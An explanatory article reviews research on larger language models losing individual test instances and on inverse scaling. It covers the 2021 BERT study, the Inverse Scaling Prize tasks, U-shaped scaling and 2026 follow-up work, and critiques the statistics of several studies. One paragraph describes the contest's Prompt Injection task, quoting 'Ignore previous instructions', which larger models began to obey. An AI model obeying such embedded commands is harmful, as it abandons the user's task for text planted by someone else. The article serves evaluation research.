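The results come from BERT models with 11 million to 340 million parameters, finetuned for three English classification tasks. They don't show how often losses occur in much larger models, or in models that write text or follow instructions without finetuning for each task. The published decaying fractions cover only test examples from the same sources as the training data. Zhong and colleagues also ran their models on several less familiar datasets, including one designed to defeat common shortcuts, but didn't report decaying fractions for them.

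The decaying fraction compares sizes averaged over many training runs. Replacing one particular model with another will usually cause more losses than this fraction indicates. In the naive comparison, switching from BASE to LARGE lost the correct answer on 4.5% of MNLI instances, while the test attributes losses on at least 2.1% of instances to size. Retraining LARGE with a different seed would probably recover some of those answers and lose others, but would be unlikely to fix the instances that LARGE gets wrong in almost every run.

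### The case for publishing predictions

Zhong and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' individual predictions as well as the models. Many groups pretrain and finetune in nearly the same way, so sharing predictions would save them from repeating the computation. Models were also becoming too large for most researchers to run. By 2021 the largest had over a trillion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as BERT LARGE. Published predictions would let people study such models without running them.

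*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format and community repository that can hold this kind of data. Besides the overall score, contributors can upload a file with the input, reference answer and score for each test example. If two groups report different scores for the same model on the same test, the repository keeps both, along with the software and settings used to produce each. For the decay test, contributors would need to upload several independent runs of each model.

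## How the finding relates to later work on inverse scaling

Zhong and colleagues found that larger models do worse than smaller ones on scattered instances, even as their average score rises. Later research has paid more attention to inverse scaling, in which the average score on a whole task falls as models grow or receive more training compute.

### From lost instances to a lost task

The same models can show either result, depending on how someone groups the questions. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions, 60 of which contain a double negative:

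| Questions | Number | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a double negative | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| All others | 940 | 645 | 795 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |

Accuracy on the whole test rises from 70% with the small model to 80% with the large one, although the large model fails almost every double-negative question. On a new test of 300 such questions, accuracy would fall from about 92% to about 8%, which would count as inverse scaling.

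Building such a test requires a describable feature shared by the questions on which larger models do worse. Zhong and colleagues looked for one among their decaying instances and found none. Making a dataset of the decaying instances wouldn't help, because any set of questions chosen because accuracy fell on them will show a fall in accuracy.

If average accuracy on a task falls, accuracy must have fallen on at least one instance. Accuracy on a single instance can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so if the true accuracy on a task falls by 20 points, at least 20% of its instances are decaying.

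The two lines of research also train their models differently. Zhong and colleagues finetuned every model on labelled examples of the task, while most work on inverse scaling tests models trained to predict text but not trained on the task. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) argue that learning to predict text can encourage wrong answers, because people's writing contains many stock phrases and mistakes. That argument doesn't readily explain why BERT LARGE fails on some sentence pairs after finetuning on about 350,000 labelled pairs.

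### Was the 2021 paper a precursor?

The 2021 paper addressed a related question earlier, so it is fair to call it a "precursor" in timing, but nothing in the citations suggests that it influenced the later work. McKenzie and colleagues take the term "inverse scaling" from TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Larger models answered fewer of these questions correctly. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent inabilities?*, credit the same source.

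McKenzie and colleagues also survey earlier examples of inverse scaling, on subjects from social bias to computer code, but they do not cite the 2021 paper.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Each entry needed at least 300 examples and a plot of results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many entries didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

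The organisers sorted the winning tasks by four suspected causes:

- **Strong prior:** the model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt. Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", it prefers "fonder" (the task Memo Trap).
- **Unwanted imitation:** the model copies mistakes that are common in its training text, such as errors of logic (Modus Tollens).
- **Distractor task:** the model does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if it didn't contain the word "not" (NeQA).
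- **Misleading examples:** the prompt contains correct worked examples that also fit a wrong rule (Hindsight Neglect).

Hindsight Neglect starts with ten worked examples in which bets with good odds made money and bets with bad odds lost money. In the final question, a bet with bad odds makes money. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins, and the model must judge whether he made the right decision. The expected value is 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70, so the answer is no. But the ten examples also fit the rule that a bet was right if it made money. Small models score around chance, while larger ones follow this wrong rule and score below chance.

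The contest and the 2021 study guarded against different errors. Entrants developed their tasks with public models such as GPT-3 and might have picked examples that only those models get wrong, so the organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Zhong and colleagues had no such check, and a quirk of BERT could explain some of the cases where their larger models did worse.

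Wrong labels alone can produce inverse scaling. If someone swapped all the labels in a simple true-or-false test, better models would score worse. Crowd workers therefore answered at least 50 questions from each winning task, and they agreed with 98–100% of the labels. The 66% from the 2021 label check isn't comparable because it covers only instances that the large models almost always got wrong, while the crowd workers saw questions from the whole task.

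The contest did not use repeated training runs to measure noise. With hundreds of questions per task, noise in single answers mostly averages out, and one unlucky run can't explain a fall across several separately trained series. Averaging helps less when every question has the same answer. In Modus Tollens the right answer is always "Yes", so a slight preference for "Yes" or "No" can push a model's score close to 100% or 0%. When the organisers tracked Anthropic's models through training, accuracy on this task flipped several times at every model size.

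### When accuracy recovers at larger sizes

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on one improved steadily with size, and the other six showed U-shaped scaling, in which performance fell and then rose.

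They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and the largest can do the real task. They didn't test this explanation, but the results on Hindsight Neglect fit it. McKenzie and colleagues note that accuracy on that task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

When a curve is U-shaped, the largest model can still do worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models did worse than the small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap and NeQA, and that the largest did worse than the smallest on a fourth, Modus Tollens. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge this. They classify tasks by the shape of the curve, whereas the 2021 test compares one model size with another. By that comparison, PaLM's largest model does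 worse than its smallest on all four tasks.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to copy or capitalise sentences, one of which contains a command such as "Ignore previous instructions". Past a certain scale, models did worse as they began to follow the command.

Performance depends on the prompt as well as the model's size. With one worked example in the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that none of the four remaining tasks showed inverse scaling. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, four tasks, including NeQA, improved steadily with model size.

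Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have nearly solved some of the contest tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that all the models they tested scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, another contest task. The study varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, but when a model scores above 98%, a smaller one can beat it by less than two points.

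### A 2026 claim about individual problems

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) again compared models on individual test examples. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by 28.4 points on average.

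Hakim selected these problems because the small models' average accuracy on them was more than 5 points higher than the large models'. The threshold is meant to screen out random variation, but without a random baseline we can't tell how many problems would pass it by chance.

Small models could often outscore large ones on a problem by chance alone. The paper lists 19 small models and four large ones, although its text gives 10 and 11. If all 23 had the same 70% chance of solving a problem, independently of each other, the small group's success rate would be more than 5 percentage points higher about 38% of the time, and its lead in those cases would average 26 points. With groups of 10 and 11, this would happen about 40% of the time, with an average lead of roughly 19 points.

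Real problems vary much more than this, so the calculation doesn't show that the 115 cases are noise. But it shows that a large average gap is weak evidence when the problems were chosen for that gap. Hakim's p-values below 0.001 are weak evidence for the same reason, since they come from the same selected problems.

The 2021 test could not be applied directly here, because its theorem assumes independent runs of each size. These models come from different developers and were trained on different data. All four of the large models are versions of Meta's Llama, and two are the base and instruction-tuned forms of the same model. If Llama models do badly on a certain question format, the result will look like an effect of size. Hakim also doesn't report checking the labels, so some of the large models' answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

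### Does asking for brief answers settle it?

Hakim argues that large models fail on these problems because they write too much. In an experiment on the 115 problems, seven models answered with the normal prompt and again with instructions to be brief. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The effect varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Selected problems | Small models' lead, normal prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
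|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |

If the gain is real, many of the losses come from how the models respond to a prompt rather than from a lack of ability. That would matter in practice, since changing a prompt is much easier than changing a model. But brevity did not help on BoolQ, which supplied the most problems, and the two reversals are based on only 24 problems.

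The experiment also can't rule out chance as the source of the original gaps. Any new prompt changes some answers, and models selected for failing have more room to improve than to get worse. Hakim takes the small models' slight drop as evidence that brevity itself made the difference. But an average over four models is much noisier than one over 19, so chance failures by the large models probably did more to decide which problems qualified. A rebound would then show up mainly in the large models. (Two of the four "large" models in the experiment have fewer than 70 billion parameters and played no part in measuring the original gap, so this applies less to them.)

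The brief prompts also changed the answer format for multiple-choice questions, requiring a letter and one sentence of explanation, which the normal prompt did not. The scoring software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier for the software to read. In a hand check of 200 random responses, the software had read 98.5% correctly, but its errors could be more common among problems selected because the large models failed them.

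Hakim didn't try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems is about 30 more right answers. If brevity lowered the large models' accuracy on the rest by just 2.2 points, the overall benefit would disappear. Testing all 1,485 problems with the brief prompt, and with a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity, would distinguish between these explanations.

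Other evidence on long answers is mixed. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks they designed to test this, such as counting two pieces of fruit in a prompt full of irrelevant numbers. But on GSM8K, the reasoning models stayed accurate as their reasoning grew longer.

### Losses by type of question

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) connect losses on single questions with losses on whole tasks. They tested 19 models from four families, all of which accept both images and text, and compared models of different sizes within each family question by question. They then grouped the questions by the benchmarks' own categories, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. Zhong and colleagues had suggested using extra labels like these to look for patterns.

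For each pair of models and each category, Saxena and colleagues counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model led by at least five in a category of 20 or more questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8%.

In some cases, the smaller model's lead is too large to be explained by a few lucky answers. On 150 jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32-billion version 62%. On 44 questions only the smaller model was right, and on 11 only the larger one was. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, the smaller one would do this well less than once in 100,000 tries. In Molmo 2, a separately developed family, the smaller model also scored higher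 on jigsaws, by 20.7 points.

Many of the other cases could be noise. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, a given model will lead by at least five about 13% of the time. Only 133 of the 375 cases had a p-value below 0.05, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues call these p-values exploratory because they selected the cases using the same data.

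Three of the study's authors examined 127 of the questions that only the smaller model got right, and by majority vote classed 84.3% as real errors by the larger model. The team also retested both models in every case with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, but the larger one moved ahead in 101. Some of that change may have come from chance leads disappearing on a second test, as with the brief prompts.

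When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family with more than two sizes, the smaller one led by five or more questions in nine of 666 comparisons. Zhong and colleagues generally found that as the size gap widened, the larger model failed more of the instances that the smaller one got right. The two results are compatible because a category counts as inverse scaling only if the losses outnumber the gains, and a much larger model can lose many questions while gaining even more.
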